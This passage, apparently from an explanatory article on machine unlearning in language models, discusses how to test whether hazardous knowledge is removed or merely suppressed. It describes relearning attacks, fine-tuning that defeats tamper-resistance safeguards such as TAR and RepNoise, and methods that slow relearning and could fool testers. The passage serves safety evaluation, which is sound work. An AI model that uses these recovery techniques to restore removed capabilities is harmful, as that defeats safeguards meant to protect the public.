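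The same approximation may explain why Siddiqui and colleagues found that the distance the weights moved during unlearning predicted resistance to relearning. A change of size e along a direction with curvature λ raises the loss by about ½·λ·e². Where the curvature is a hundredth as large, the weights have to move ten times as far to cause the same amount of forgetting, and relearning takes about 100 times as long. This approximation holds only for small changes to the weights, and the explanation assumes that relearning moves them back towards their original values.

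### How much retraining is enough

By this arithmetic, failure to recover a capability after 100 steps doesn't rule out recovery after 10,000. Xiao and colleagues argue that extra training on related examples may never restore the minor components, because these components hold details specific to each example and the gradients from different examples cancel. They support this with a stronger attack that trains the unlearned model's activations to match the original's on T. The average probability of the right answer on held-out cybersecurity questions rose only from 25.8% to 28.7%. An attacker who has the original model wouldn't need to attack the unlearned one, but a verifier who has both could use this test.

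The retraining method and settings matter as much as the length of training. Deeb and Roger tested a model protected by RepNoise, which adds noise to harmful representations to make fine-tuning harder. After an extensive search over learning rates and training lengths, they matched the accuracy they got from fine-tuning the original model. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) claims that the safeguards from its method, TAR, survive thousands of steps of fine-tuning. But Deeb and Roger point out that the paper's own results show that TAR is vulnerable to parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small set of weights.

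Some unlearning methods are designed to slow relearning. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) proposes a method meant to raise the condition number of the weights on the chosen data. The condition number measures how unevenly a problem responds in different directions, and gradient descent tends to be slow when it is high. The method repeatedly blends the model's weights with random ones, because untrained networks usually have higher condition numbers than trained ones. Enough blending would erase everything the model learned, but with less, some knowledge could remain and a tester could mistake slow training for its absence.

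A test that trains on some facts and questions the model about others can also miss suppression. Deeb and Roger expect it to fail if a separate mechanism hides each fact, because undoing one mechanism would leave the other facts hidden. The six-version experiment gives a milder example of a test that targets the wrong mechanism. Removing the direction behind ILU-RMU's refusals reduced its refusal rate from 98% to 0% but recovered no biology knowledge, while training on arithmetic raised its biology score by nearly 24 points.

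Capabilities are harder to test, because their parts are rarely independent. Programming, for example, can't be split into two unrelated halves, one for training the model and one for testing whether it has lost the ability to program. Deeb and Roger accept that their method doesn't cover such cases. The alternative is to compare the unlearned model with one that never had the capability, as Michaud and colleagues could in small networks. For a large language model, that requires training a second model of similar general ability without the relevant material.

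If the unlearned model needs as much training as the comparison model, any suppressed knowledge that remains gives no advantage to an attacker using that training recipe. This result helps in deciding whether to release the weights, but it doesn't prove removal, because another recipe might be quicker. Likewise, if researchers have validated a score only against relearning, it can at best predict how the model will respond to the kinds of retraining they tried.
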